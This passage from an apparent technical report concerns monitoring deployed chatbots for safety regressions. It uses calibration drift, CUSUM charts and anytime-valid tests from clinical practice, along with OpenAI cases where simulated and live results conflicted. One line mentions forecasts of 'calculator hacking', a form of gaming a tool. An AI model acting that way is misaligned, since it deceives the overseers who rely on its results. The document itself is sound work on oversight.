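Privacy restrictions leave out other cases. The live rates that Williams and colleagues measured exclude traffic from the API, the interface through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. A regression confined to a companion app built by another company would not affect these rates. Before the analysis, OpenAI also automatically removed details that identified people or linked conversations to accounts. This protects users, but without some other link, an analyst can't tell that two conversations came from the same person and would miss a risk that emerges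 across several conversations.

Engineers may be unable to read users' conversations, a limit that slowed Anthropic's search for the faults of August 2025. An automatic grader can still process the conversations and return only totals. But unless someone can read at least a small sample, nobody can check whether the grader's flags are right, and a sudden rise in flags becomes very hard to interpret. Developers can ask some users for permission to have clinicians review their conversations, though users who agree may differ from those who don't.

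Live traffic also leaves out users who have quit. If a version handles distress so badly that people stop using it, they send it no more crisis messages, and its later failure rate may look better. A version that encourages dependence could instead keep people talking, so that their many harmless exchanges dilute the bad ones. Clinical trials deal with dropouts by analysing everyone assigned to a treatment, whether or not they continued. A developer can likewise divide the number of people who received a bad answer from each version by the number assigned to it, and report separately how many left.

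### User reports

User reports don't depend on the classifier, so they can expose its blind spots. They are much less useful for measuring how often failures happen. Suppose a service handles a billion messages a week, 0.05% of them from people in crisis, and users report one in 1,000 bad answers to such messages. If 5% of the answers are bad, the developer receives about 25 reports a week. A rise to 20% would bring 100, which is easy to notice. But a newspaper story that made users three times as likely to report a bad answer would bring 75 reports with no change in the model.

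User reports work best for failures that users can recognise, such as factual errors, which they can often check themselves. But someone with a delusion may welcome an answer that confirms it, and someone who has become emotionally dependent on a chatbot is unlikely to complain about its warmth. Complaints about these harms could even decline as the model gets worse. A developer should therefore read every report about a high-stakes answer, look for similar cases in live traffic, and estimate their frequency by sampling instead of by counting complaints.

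### Live experiments

Comparing failures before and after a release can mislead, because failure rates can change from week to week even under the same model. In a live experiment, or A/B test, the developer avoids this problem by randomly giving some users the new version while the others keep the old one. Both groups are measured over the same period, so a news event or a school holiday affects them equally.

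The comparison also cancels many of the classifier's errors, as long as the classifier treats both groups alike. That condition can fail if the classifier reads the model's answers as well as the user's messages. For example, if one version mentions crisis lines more often, the classifier may flag more of its conversations as crises. The developer should therefore use a classifier that reads only the user's messages. Even then, the two versions may lead people to write different things later in the conversation.

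Experiments that compare the rate of rare failures in two versions need a lot of traffic. In the live measurements for GPT-5.4, about 4 in 100,000 answers broke OpenAI's self-harm policy. Detecting a doubling to 8 in 100,000 with 80% power takes about 590,000 graded answers per version. A service with 100,000 messages a week would need nearly twelve weeks to collect enough answers for both versions, and during that time half its users would be talking to a version that might be worse. The true number is higher because several bad answers can come from the same person and so are not independent.

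### The August 2026 update

OpenAI had to weigh conflicting evidence when it replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers in August 2026. It published these scores, with the HealthBench score adjusted for answer length.

| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 51.4 | – | – | 55.0 |
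| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | – | – | 54.0 |
| Self-harm, simulated | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Self-harm, fixed | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Mental health, simulated | 99.6% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance, simulated | 96.5% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.1% |

In the simulated self-harm conversations, the share of answers that broke policy tripled from 3.3% for the June update to 9.9% for Sol, a regression OpenAI called statistically significant. But in live experiments it saw no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate the disparity between the simulated and live results.

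The health scores and the self-harm regression have different baselines. OpenAI compared Sol's health scores with those of the original GPT-5.5 Instant, which Sol also outperformed in simulated self-harm conversations. The regression is relative to the June update, which had made large gains on self-harm. Sol lost more than half of those gains in simulated conversations.

The lower score is unlikely to be due to chance alone. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day, scored 91.1%, and the July version of Sol had scored 85.6% in an earlier publication. The June score doesn't look like a fluke either, because the June update also improved on fixed self-harm conversations and on self-harm prompts with images. Sol kept nearly all of the gain on the fixed conversations, where OpenAI grades only the last answer, so its weakness may develop during a conversation. However,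 each simulated conversation contributes many graded answers, so a few conversations that went badly could account for much of the drop. If OpenAI's significance test treated every answer as independent, it overstated the evidence.

The live experiment may have been too small to detect the same loss. Suppose OpenAI graded 100,000 answers per version and found four bad answers about self-harm from each. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two failure rates would run from about 0.2 to 5, so the data would be compatible with a tripling of the failure rate. To show whether this is the explanation, OpenAI would have to publish the number of users, crisis conversations and bad answers for each version, with a confidence interval for the difference.

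The two results could also both be right. OpenAI designed the simulated users to be adversarial, and few real people may push a chatbot as hard. Suppose 2% of real crisis conversations resemble the simulated ones. If the failure rate triples in those, as it did in the test, and stays at 1% in the rest, the overall failure rate in crisis conversations rises only from 1.05% to 1.18%. Detecting that would take about 99,000 crisis messages per version, or nearly 200 million messages of ordinary traffic. OpenAI could test this explanation by comparing the versions only on the live conversations most like the simulated ones, in length and in how hard the user pushes. Replaying the openings of those conversations with both models would give more cases without showing users the answers.

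Alternatively, ChatGPT's safeguards may have prevented the failures. OpenAI tests the model without them, but the live service can move a sensitive conversation to a safer model and supply notes about earlier warning signs. The offline tests also used the lowest reasoning setting, while Plus and Pro users could choose a higher one. To investigate, OpenAI could record which model and setting produced each live answer and run the simulated users against the complete service.

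The graders may also apply different standards. OpenAI defines a failure in the simulated test as an answer that violates its safety policies, but does not define the "undesirable responses" it looked for in live use. To compare the graders, OpenAI could mix live and simulated answers, hide where each came from, and have both graders and a panel of clinicians judge them. The live result is much less reassuring if the live grader accepts answers that the clinicians reject, or if a sample of unflagged conversations contains many crises that the live classifier missed.

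A small experiment and an unusually hostile test would be enough to explain the conflict, even if the graders worked correctly. The August publication does not include the counts needed to confirm this. OpenAI has kept the simulated test, which also appears in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report for its October update.

### Earlier disagreements

In November 2025, OpenAI had already got conflicting results from its tests and live measurements of GPT-5.1. It compared GPT-5.1 Instant with the October 2025 model, and GPT-5.1 Thinking with GPT-5 Thinking.

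| Topic and model | Fixed test, old → new | New model in live use | Statistical confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health, Instant | 94.4% → 88.3% | Slightly better | Low |
| Mental health, Thinking | 46.6% → 68.4% | Slightly better | Low |
| Emotional reliance, Instant | 98.6% → 94.5% | Worse | Low |
| Emotional reliance, Thinking | 81.2% → 78.5% | Better | High |
| Self-harm intent, Instant | 89.3% → 90.9% | No change | Low |
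| Self-harm intent, Thinking | 95.9% → 95.8% | Better | Low |

The live results for self-harm cover the whole topic, including requests for instructions, on which Thinking's test score fell from 97.9% to 95.0%. OpenAI said the live figures had wide error bars because bad answers are rare and its A/B tests were relatively small. It published no counts for GPT-5.1 either, but readers can tell from the confidence labels, which the August publication lacks, that most of the live results deserve little weight.

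The live result for emotional reliance in Thinking contradicts the fixed test. A shortage of live cases can't easily explain this, because it is the only live result with high confidence. The 2.7-point fall on the test may be chance, or Thinking may handle ordinary conversations better but recover less well from the bad earlier answers that OpenAI puts into its test conversations.

For GPT-5.4, the simulated test and live traffic disagreed in the opposite direction. In simulated conversations about emotional reliance, the share of acceptable answers rose from 95.3% for GPT-5.2 to 98.5% for GPT-5.4, according to scores OpenAI published in July 2026. But in the live traffic that Williams and colleagues measured, answers encouraging emotional reliance became 2.5 times as common. They compared traffic over time and did not run a randomised experiment, so a change in users or in ChatGPT's standing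 instructions may have contributed. A developer who looked only at the simulated test would have expected these answers to become rarer.

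## Tracking calibration over time

A hospital can check a risk model against what happens to its patients, whereas a chatbot developer needs a grader to decide whether a live answer was bad. If the model predicts each patient's probability of dying within 30 days, the hospital can compare those predictions with the actual deaths a month later. Repeating this comparison can show that the predicted probabilities have become less accurate even while medicine's usual headline metric, the c-statistic (or area under the ROC curve), stays level, as happened with EuroSCORE.

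### What the c-statistic misses

Suppose a model sorts 3,000 patients into three groups of 1,000, with predicted risks of death of 1%, 4% and 10%. The table shows three invented outcomes.

| | Predictions correct | Every risk doubled | Predictions too extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths in the 1% group | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Deaths in the 4% group | 40 | 80 | 45 |
| Deaths in the 10% group | 100 | 200 | 75 |
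| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1.05 | 0.41 |
| c-statistic | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

Doubling every risk leaves the patients in the same order, so the c-statistic does not reveal the change. It even rises slightly, because survivors are now a little rarer in the top group. But if the hospital gives extra monitoring to patients with a predicted risk above 6%, the middle group does not get it, even though 8% of that group now die.

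The observed-to-expected ratio, or O:E, divides the number of deaths by the sum of the predicted risks:

O:E = Σyᵢ / Σpᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if patient i died and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the predicted risk. A ratio above 1 means that the model underestimates risk. The calibration intercept measures the same kind of error on the scale of log-odds, logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]. It is the value of a that best fits

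logit(true risk) = a + logit(pᵢ).

The ideal calibration intercept is 0. An intercept of 0.78 means the odds of death are about 2.2 times what the model predicted, since e^0.78 ≈ 2.2.

The calibration slope shows whether the predictions are spread too widely. It is the value of b that best fits

logit(true risk) = a′ + b × logit(pᵢ),

with an ideal value of 1. A lower value means that the predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. In the last column of the table, the two errors cancel in the total, so only the slope of 0.41 exposes them. But the slope is close to 1 when every risk doubles. Stevens and Poppe, in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, warn that a slope of 1 can go with good or bad calibration, and note that the paper that introduced the measure called it a measure of "spread".

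A calibration curve shows more detail. For each predicted risk p, it plots the share of patients with that prediction who had the event:

r(p) = P(y = 1 | predicted risk = p).

If predictions are perfectly calibrated, the calibration curve is a diagonal line. Estimating the curve takes more data than estimating the calibration intercept and slope. *Calibration* (2019), an opinion article on medical prediction, cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for the curve, and accepts the intercept and slope alone for smaller datasets.

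The same article describes two models of heart-disease risk that a validation study tested on two million people in Britain. NICE Framingham scored slightly higher than QRISK2 on the headline metric, the c-statistic (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

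Moving a model to a new hospital can also harm its calibration. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a thyroid-cancer model that still ranked outside patients well, with a c-statistic near 0.90, but had a calibration slope of 0.304. Its observed-to-expected ratio was 0.613, meaning that about 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted.

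### Evidence from hospitals

One of the clearest examples of calibration drift comes from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues recount how Sharon Davis and other researchers used admissions from 2003 to build models that predict kidney injury during a hospital stay. The researchers used several algorithms, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, and tested the models on patients admitted up to 2012. The c-statistics stayed at roughly 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated risk.

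The share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over those years. If a model's average prediction had stayed at 7.7%, this fall alone would have lowered its O:E to about 0.8. The patients also became older, and more of them had cancer or diabetes, which could have raised the predictions while the real rate was falling.

*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven methods for predicting kidney injury and death within 30 days in VA admissions. All seven kept their discrimination but lost calibration over time. Random forests and neural networks drifted less than regression models, although one logistic regression model for mortality, with a penalty to keep its coefficients small, did about as well as the random forest. A hospital can therefore reduce drift by choosing a suitable method, but it still has to monitor the model.

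A change in how common an event is can be enough to cause this pattern. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated a steadily falling event rate. At the end, the average C-index, a version of the c-statistic for survival times, was 0.81 with or without model updates. The slope also stayed within 0.02 of its ideal value. But without updates, the intercept moved further from zero at every check.

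Calibration does not always drift so clearly. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), by researchers at the software company Dedalus HealthCare and several partners, examined separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. The researchers used records of about 370,000 cases, training the models on earlier years and testing them on patients up to 2021. The c-statistics stayed between about 0.90 and 0.98, with no significant differences between years.

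At the community hospital, the calibration curves for delirium and sepsis moved away from the diagonal at high predicted risks. At the other hospital, a heart and diabetes centre, the sepsis curve shifted slightly. The curves for both kidney models remained stable. However, neither the average nor the largest gap between predicted and observed risk clearly increased over the years, so the evidence for a shift comes mostly from the shape of the curves.

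It is also unclear whether the models' predictions had become worse. The kidney labels came from laboratory values and a fixed rule, but the delirium and sepsis labels came from the diagnosis codes that staff assigned at discharge. The researchers suspect that changes in coding may explain the difference. A hospital that starts to code delirium more thoroughly will record more delirium even if its patients have not changed.

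To judge whether the shifts mattered for care, the researchers compared the models' net benefit from year to year:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

TP is the number of correct alerts, FP the number of false alerts, N the number of patients, and t the risk threshold at which the model raises an alert. A low threshold implies that missing a case is much worse than raising a false alert, so each false alert gets little weight. No two years differed significantly.

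But sepsis alerts at the community hospital rose from 11.9% of patients in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis stayed at about 1.7%. If the 53 extra alerts per 1,000 patients were all false, they would reduce net benefit at the model's threshold of 2.67% by as much as missing about 1.5 of the roughly 17 sepsis cases. A non-significant test does not rule out a loss of that size. Net benefit also does not account for what happens if staff receive 45% more alerts and begin to ignore them.

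### A detector that learns from every patient

Checking calibration once a year can leave a drifting model in use for months. In 2020, Davis and colleagues published a system that updates its estimate of a model's calibration with each new patient. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) describe the system's parts and apply it to data from ten years of surgery at VA hospitals.

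The system keeps a calibration curve that moves as outcomes arrive. In its simplest form, the curve is the slope formula above, with an intercept a and a slope b. When the outcome y of a patient with predicted risk p becomes known, the system adjusts both numbers:

a ← a + η(y − r)

b ← b + η(y − r) × logit(p),

where r is the risk on the current curve and η is a small step size. This is online gradient descent, which learns from one case at a time.

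For a patient with a predicted risk of 4% and a step size of 0.01, a death raises *a* by 0.0096 and a survival lowers it by 0.0004. If 4% of such patients die, these changes cancel out on average. If the true risk has doubled to 8%, *a* begins to rise. With *b* held at 1, the curve would take about 1,450 patients to get halfway from 4% to 8%. A larger step size would speed this up but also make the curve jump more after each death. The real system adjusts its step sizes automatically.

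Next, the system measures how far each new prediction is from the current curve. If the model predicts 4% and the curve gives 6%, the error is 2 percentage points. The resulting series of errors is much smoother than if the system compared predictions with single outcomes, because then every death would look like a huge error.

A method called adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, then looks for a rise in the errors. It keeps a window of recent errors and tries cutting it into an older part with n₀ patients and a newer part with n₁. The two parts count as different if their averages differ by more than

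√(2σ²L/m) + 2L/(3m),

where m = n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁), σ² is the variance of the errors in the window, L = ln[2(n₀ + n₁)/δ], and δ controls the rate of false alarms. Suppose the older part contains 5,000 patients, the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, and δ is 0.05. A rise of 2 points in the average error then takes about 510 new patients to detect, and a rise of 1 point takes about 1,230.

The original ADWIN responds to a change in either direction, but this system raises an alert only if the errors have grown. It then drops the older part of the window and returns the newer part, which the hospital can use to update the model. This is an advantage over a fixed-length window, such as the latest 2,000 patients used in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of hospital patients with COVID-19. The study explains that a short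 window may hold too few cases, while a long one may fail to keep up with rapid change.

Another option is to gradually give older data less weight. *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* (Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues, 2018) describes models with a "forgetting factor", which one study set to 0.99. If each update multiplies the weight of older data by 0.99, that weight halves after about 69 updates. The hospital has to choose this rate before it knows how fast things will change.

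In the 2020 tests, the system accurately detected calibration drift in both simulations and case studies. In the simulations, the windows it returned consisted mostly of patients from after the drift began. But ADWIN's guarantee against false alarms assumes independent observations, and errors measured against a slowly moving curve are not independent. A hospital should therefore test the detector on past data from a stable period before relying on its nominal false-alarm rate.

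In their surgery study, Davis and colleagues trained random forests on operations from 2013 and tracked them on about 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023. The detector led to six recalibrations of the model for unplanned readmission, four for pneumonia and two for death. Two of the readmission recalibrations came in 2014, one each in 2017 and 2018, and two in 2020, a pattern that a fixed yearly schedule would not have matched.

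Models for more common outcomes were recalibrated more often. About 9% of operations led to readmission, 2% to pneumonia and 1% to death. The mortality model may have drifted less, or drift may be harder to detect when deaths are rare.

The detector used a single curve for all patients, so it could miss a problem in a small group. Only 7.6% of the operations in 2013 were on women, so they would have had little influence on that curve. Davis and colleagues compared results by sex and race and found that updates aimed at the whole population reduced some gaps between groups and widened others.

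### Rare outcomes and late labels

The precision of the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) depends mainly on the number of events. Dividing and multiplying O:E by e^(1.96/√O), where O is the number of observed deaths, gives the ends of a rough 95% interval. If a hospital expects 20 deaths and observes 20, the interval is 0.65 to 1.55. Narrowing it to about 10% either way requires about 420 deaths, or 42,000 patients at a death rate of 1%.

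The VA surgery study had about 390 deaths per quarter. A hospital with a hundredth of that caseload would have about four per quarter and would need more than 25 years to reach 420. It could detect a large change much sooner. In about nine months it would have about a dozen expected deaths, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the death rate.

Late labels add to the delay. If a hospital tracks deaths within 30 days of surgery and counts outcomes as they arrive, it will overestimate the death rate, because it can record a death on day 3 but cannot confirm a 30-day survival until day 30. It should therefore wait at least 30 days after the last operation in a given month before counting any of that month's outcomes. With 500 patients a month, the moving curve in the earlier example would take almost three months to get halfway to the new risk, and waiting for the labels would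 add another month.

Some warning signs can be detected without outcome data. In the four deployed systems that Kopanitsa followed, missing inputs and late data were early signs of trouble. If laboratory results start to arrive six hours late, a hospital can see that the same day. But it still needs outcomes to learn whether the delay has harmed the predictions and, if so, whether they are now too high or too low.

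### When a prediction changes the outcome

Even complete and prompt labels can mislead if staff act on the model's predictions. For example, suppose the model alerts staff to everyone with a predicted risk above 6% among the 3,000 patients in the column where the predictions were correct. Extra treatment then halves the deaths in the top group from 100 to 50.

Total deaths fall to 100, against 150 predicted, so O:E drops from 1 to 0.67. The c-statistic drops from 0.71 to 0.64 because a smaller share of the deaths is now in the group the model ranked highest. The model looks worse on both measures even though it helped save 50 lives.

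Automatically recalibrating the model to match the new outcomes could then cause harm. The predicted risk for the top group would fall to about 5%, which is below the alert threshold, so staff would stop giving the extra treatment and the 50 deaths it had prevented would occur. The recalibrated model predicts patients' risk with the extra treatment, but staff need the original prediction of risk without it to see who needs help.

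To separate drift from successful treatment, a hospital needs to record who received an alert and what staff did next. Comparing treated with untreated patients is not enough, because staff usually treat the ones who look sickest. Randomly withholding some alerts would give a clean comparison but is hard to justify when the alerts may save lives. A safer option is to run the model for a trial period before launch without showing anyone its predictions, though this baseline becomes outdated as patients and care change.

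### What can be calibrated in a language model

A developer can ask a language model to give a percentage confidence with each answer to a medical question. If the model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. The developer can run the same questions on the old and new versions and compute O:E, the slope and the curve for each, counting correct answers instead of deaths.

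Suppose an update raises accuracy on 1,000 questions from 80% to 84%. The old version gave 200 answers with at least 95% confidence, and 8 of them were wrong. The new version gives 700 such answers, and 84 are wrong. If a clinic has a pharmacist check only the answers below 95% confidence, more than ten times as many errors now go unchecked, even though overall accuracy has improved.

A model generates its stated confidence as text, so a change to its standing instructions could shift that confidence even if its answers get no better or worse. The developer should therefore repeat this test whenever those instructions change.

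Token probabilities measure confidence more directly. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in that answer. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's probabilities on such questions closely matched its accuracy after pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The match was much worse after later training turned it into a chat assistant. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the result shows that a training stage can damage calibration.

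These probabilities are much less useful for longer answers. A model can phrase advice to call a crisis line in thousands of ways, so any particular wording has a tiny probability even if the model is almost certain to give that advice. A model may also assign a high probability to a harmful sentence, because token probabilities measure how likely the wording is, while harm depends on what the words mean to the reader.

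A safety classifier's scores are the closest equivalent to a hospital's risk predictions. If a classifier gives a message a 60% probability of showing suicidal thinking, clinicians can read a sample of messages with scores near 60% and count how many do. The developer can repeat this for other scores and draw a calibration curve. This check matters when the service uses a fixed score to decide whether to move a conversation to a safer model. For example, messages that score 40% might once have shown suicidal thinking 40% of the time but now show it 70% of the time. A threshold of 50% would then leave many people with suicidal thoughts in the ordinary system.

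Classifiers also avoid two of the hospitals' problems, because reviewers can label a message within days and the chatbot's reply cannot change whether that message showed suicidal thinking. A moving calibration curve could therefore work well for them. If clinicians labelled 500 messages a day, and real crises were as common in the sample as deaths were in the earlier example, the curve would take about three days to show half of the increase when the risk doubled. The developer would need importance sampling to find enough crises to label.

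A developer can also check its forecasts of failure rates in this way. In OpenAI's replay for GPT-5.4, the O:E was about 3 for emotional reliance, 0.7 for self-harm, 1.04 for false statements about tools and 21 for calculator hacking. These errors vary too much for OpenAI to correct later forecasts by multiplying them all by one factor. At 20 forecasts per release, a developer also builds a track record slowly.

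None of these measures covers the chatbot's ordinary replies, which don't state a probability of harm. A developer can have a grader estimate the probability that clinicians would reject a reply, and calibrate the grader against the clinicians' actual verdicts. The average of the grader's probabilities then estimates the rate of bad answers. If an update raises that rate from 5% to 20% and the grader's average rises with it, the grader is still calibrated, so a developer who monitored only its calibration would miss the increase.

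## Setting alarms that run for months

A developer who grades live answers every week needs a rule for when to act on a rise in failures. Suppose clinicians review 100 of the model's answers to confirmed crisis messages each week, and 1% of its answers are normally bad. That averages one bad answer a week, but by chance alone, about four weeks a year will have three or more. A useful alarm does not go off in those weeks but still detects a lasting rise to 2%.

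### False alarms from repeated testing

An ordinary significance test controls the risk of a false alarm for one look at the data. If the developer tests each week's new cases at the 5% level and nothing ever changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%.

Testing all the cases collected so far reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 32%, because each week's test shares most of its data with the previous one. But the chance keeps growing, and a developer who never stops checking will eventually get one.

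Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated the problem in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* by simulating a process that never changed. They used a standard confidence bound with a 10% error rate. The bound kept to that rate when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand, but when they checked it continually as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one error soon passed 10%.

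Over a year of weekly tests, a Bonferroni correction would allow each test about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. But it ignores the overlap between the tests, so it misses more real losses than necessary. Drug and vaccine monitors often use MaxSPRT, which takes the overlap into account. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that MaxSPRT uses a single threshold, computed in advance from the number of tests and the amount of data expected at each. That suits a study with an end date better than a chatbot that may stay in service indefinitely.

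### The cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from one case to the next. Hospitals frequently use it to monitor surgeons, according to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*. The developer chooses a normal failure rate p₀ and a bad rate p₁ that the chart should detect. Each reviewed answer then gets a score W, the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at the bad rate than at the normal one:

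W = ln(p₁/p₀) for a bad answer,

W = ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] for an acceptable one.

The chart keeps a running total S that never goes below zero:

S ← max(0, S + W).

The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold. With a normal rate of 1% and a bad rate of 2%, a bad answer adds 0.69 to S and an acceptable one subtracts 0.010, so about 68 acceptable answers cancel one bad one. If the threshold is 4.6, seven bad answers in quick succession set off the alarm.

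If the failure rate doubles to 2%, the total rises on average by

0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0102 = 0.0039 per case.

At that pace, the total would take about 1,200 cases to reach 4.6. Because the total can't fall below zero, the wait is shorter, roughly 1,000 cases, or ten weeks at 100 cases a week. As long as the rate stays at 1%, the total tends to fall, and only a long run of bad luck triggers the alarm. The table gives approximate averages for three thresholds.

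| Threshold | Cases to detect a rise to 2% | Cases to a false alarm | Time to a false alarm at 100 a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 | 600 | 6,800 | 16 months |
| 4.6 | 1,000 | 38,000 | 7 years |
| 6.0 | 1,350 | 160,000 | 31 years |

Raising the threshold delays detection by a few weeks on average, but it adds years to the average time before a false alarm. Even with a threshold of 4.6, the chance of a false alarm in any one year is about 13%.

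The choice of bad rate also matters, because *CGR-CUSUM* warns that a chart designed for the wrong increase can be slow to detect the real one. In this example, a jump to 5% would set off the alarm in fewer than 200 cases. But if the rate rises only to 1.4%, the total still tends to fall, and the alarm would go off only by chance. A developer who wants to detect such a small rise needs a chart with a lower bad rate and has to accept a longer delay.

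### A comparison from urology

In *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* (2020), Inadomi, Singh and colleagues compared four charts for detecting unnecessary bone scans in men with prostate cancer. They simulated a practice with 26 eligible patients a quarter where the share of unnecessary scans rose from 5.9% to 11.4%. To make the comparison fair, they tuned every chart to a 10% chance of a false signal over five years.

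The p-chart, which judges each quarter separately, was the slowest, taking an average of 23.0 quarters. A CUSUM based on quarterly totals took 7.2, and one updated after every patient took 6.7. An exponentially weighted moving average, which estimates the current rate by giving recent results more weight, was the fastest at 5.5 quarters. Inadomi and colleagues also found the moving average easier to read than a CUSUM because it displays a rate.

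The p-chart's poor performance is the most useful finding, because earlier studies had found only modest differences between moving averages and CUSUMs. A developer who checks each week's failure rate on a dashboard is using much the same method as a p-chart. Adaptive windows, which Davis and colleagues used to detect calibration drift, can also be weak at detecting small, gradual changes, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*.

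Even the fastest chart needed more than a year, because 5.5 quarters contain only about 143 patients.

### Alarms that allow constant checking

A CUSUM makes false alarms infrequent, but it will eventually raise one. Some newer methods offer a stronger guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) calls a monitor valid if its chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

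One way to get this guarantee is to imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, before each review, that the answer will be bad. The odds are fair if the failure rate is 1%. In the running example, a bad answer doubles the gambler's money and an acceptable one costs about 1% of it. At a failure rate of 1%, the gambler's expected wealth stays at one dollar:

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.9899 = 1.

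Ville's inequality then limits the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars to 1 in 20. A developer who sounds the alarm at 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm, even if they check after every case. Statisticians call the gambler's wealth an e-process.

The logarithm of this wealth is the CUSUM total without the floor at zero, and the missing floor can greatly delay the alarm. If the failure rate is 2% from the start, the gambler reaches 20 dollars after about 830 cases. But after a year at 1%, the gambler has only about a ten-millionth of a dollar left. If the rate then doubles, the alarm needs nearly 5,000 more cases, or almost another year. A gambler who bets less when failures are scarce loses less money, which shortens this delay.

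Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way around the problem by starting a new test at every time point and sounding the alarm when any test crosses its threshold. This no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, but it guarantees that the average time to one is at least 1/δ steps, where δ is the error rate of each test. The CUSUM is a special case. If a new gambler starts at each case, the CUSUM's total always equals the logarithm of the richest gambler's wealth. The guaranteed average can be far below the real one. A threshold of 4.6 corresponds to 100 dollars, or δ = 1%, which guarantees an average of at least 100 cases before a false alarm, but the real average is about 38,000.

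Podkopaev and Ramdas's own test uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true failure rate at once. Before release, the developer calculates an upper bound U on the normal failure rate from a labelled sample. After release, the developer updates a lower bound L on the live rate whenever new labels arrive. The alarm sounds when

L > U + ε,

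where ε is the largest increase the developer will tolerate. The chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error rates.

The test requires losses to fall within a fixed range, as they do when each case is marked good or bad. It also needs independent cases and correct labels, though the labels may arrive late. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted the images in several ways and set the tolerance at 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently set off the alarm. The test correctly raised no alarm on unaltered images.

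One version of the test allows the traffic to keep changing, but it tracks the average failure rate since release, so a good first year can mask a later rise in failures. If the rate doubles from 1% to 2% after a year and the tolerance is half a percentage point, the average takes another year to reach the 1.5% limit. A CUSUM or a series of restarted tests detects a sudden decline long after release much faster. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proposes a restarted test that, on average, detects larger increases in failures sooner.

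### When labels are scarce or change later

A language model can grade far more answers than clinicians can, but its verdicts may be biased. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two kinds of label. In its simplest form, their estimate is

failure rate = F + (H − G),

where F is the model-graded failure rate on the cases that no human has labelled. H and G are the human and model verdicts on the cases that have both kinds of label. If the grader overlooks a third of the bad answers, H − G corrects for this on average. The guarantee against false alarms therefore holds however poor the grader is, although a poor one saves little time.

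In their language-model experiment, each step had one true label and 15 model-made ones. The researchers introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average failure rate crossed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at around step 500, or around step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the grader, compared with 530 for true labels alone. Better graders help, but the alarm still came long after the limit was crossed, even though the researchers accepted a fairly high 25% risk of a false alarm.

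Labels can also change after a test has used them. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential methods usually assume that the data from earlier looks stay the same. If a clinical panel overturns some of last month's verdicts, or the developer rewrites its policy on acceptable answers, the old total no longer measures the same thing. To avoid this, a developer can wait until a case's verdict is final before adding it to the chart, and start a new chart with a new baseline whenever the policy changes.

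### Seasons and unstable baselines

An alarm can also go off because the cases have become harder. Cordier, Le Thien and colleagues (2024), in *A time-adjusted control chart for monitoring surgical outcome variations*, studied 151,588 hospital stays for bowel surgery in France. In summer, when hospitals do fewer planned operations and treat sicker patients, 4.2% of patients died, compared with 3.9% over the whole year. The researchers drew charts for 148 hospitals, with and without an adjustment for the season and the year. Of the 59 signals that appeared on either kind of chart, 19 appeared only with the adjustment or only without it.

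Better record-keeping can have a similar effect. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of weekly monitoring in the United States, in which an older whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although earlier studies had shown the opposite. Recorded seizure rates had been rising strongly over the years, most likely because data collection had improved. A chatbot developer could make the same mistake after introducing a grader that catches more bad answers.

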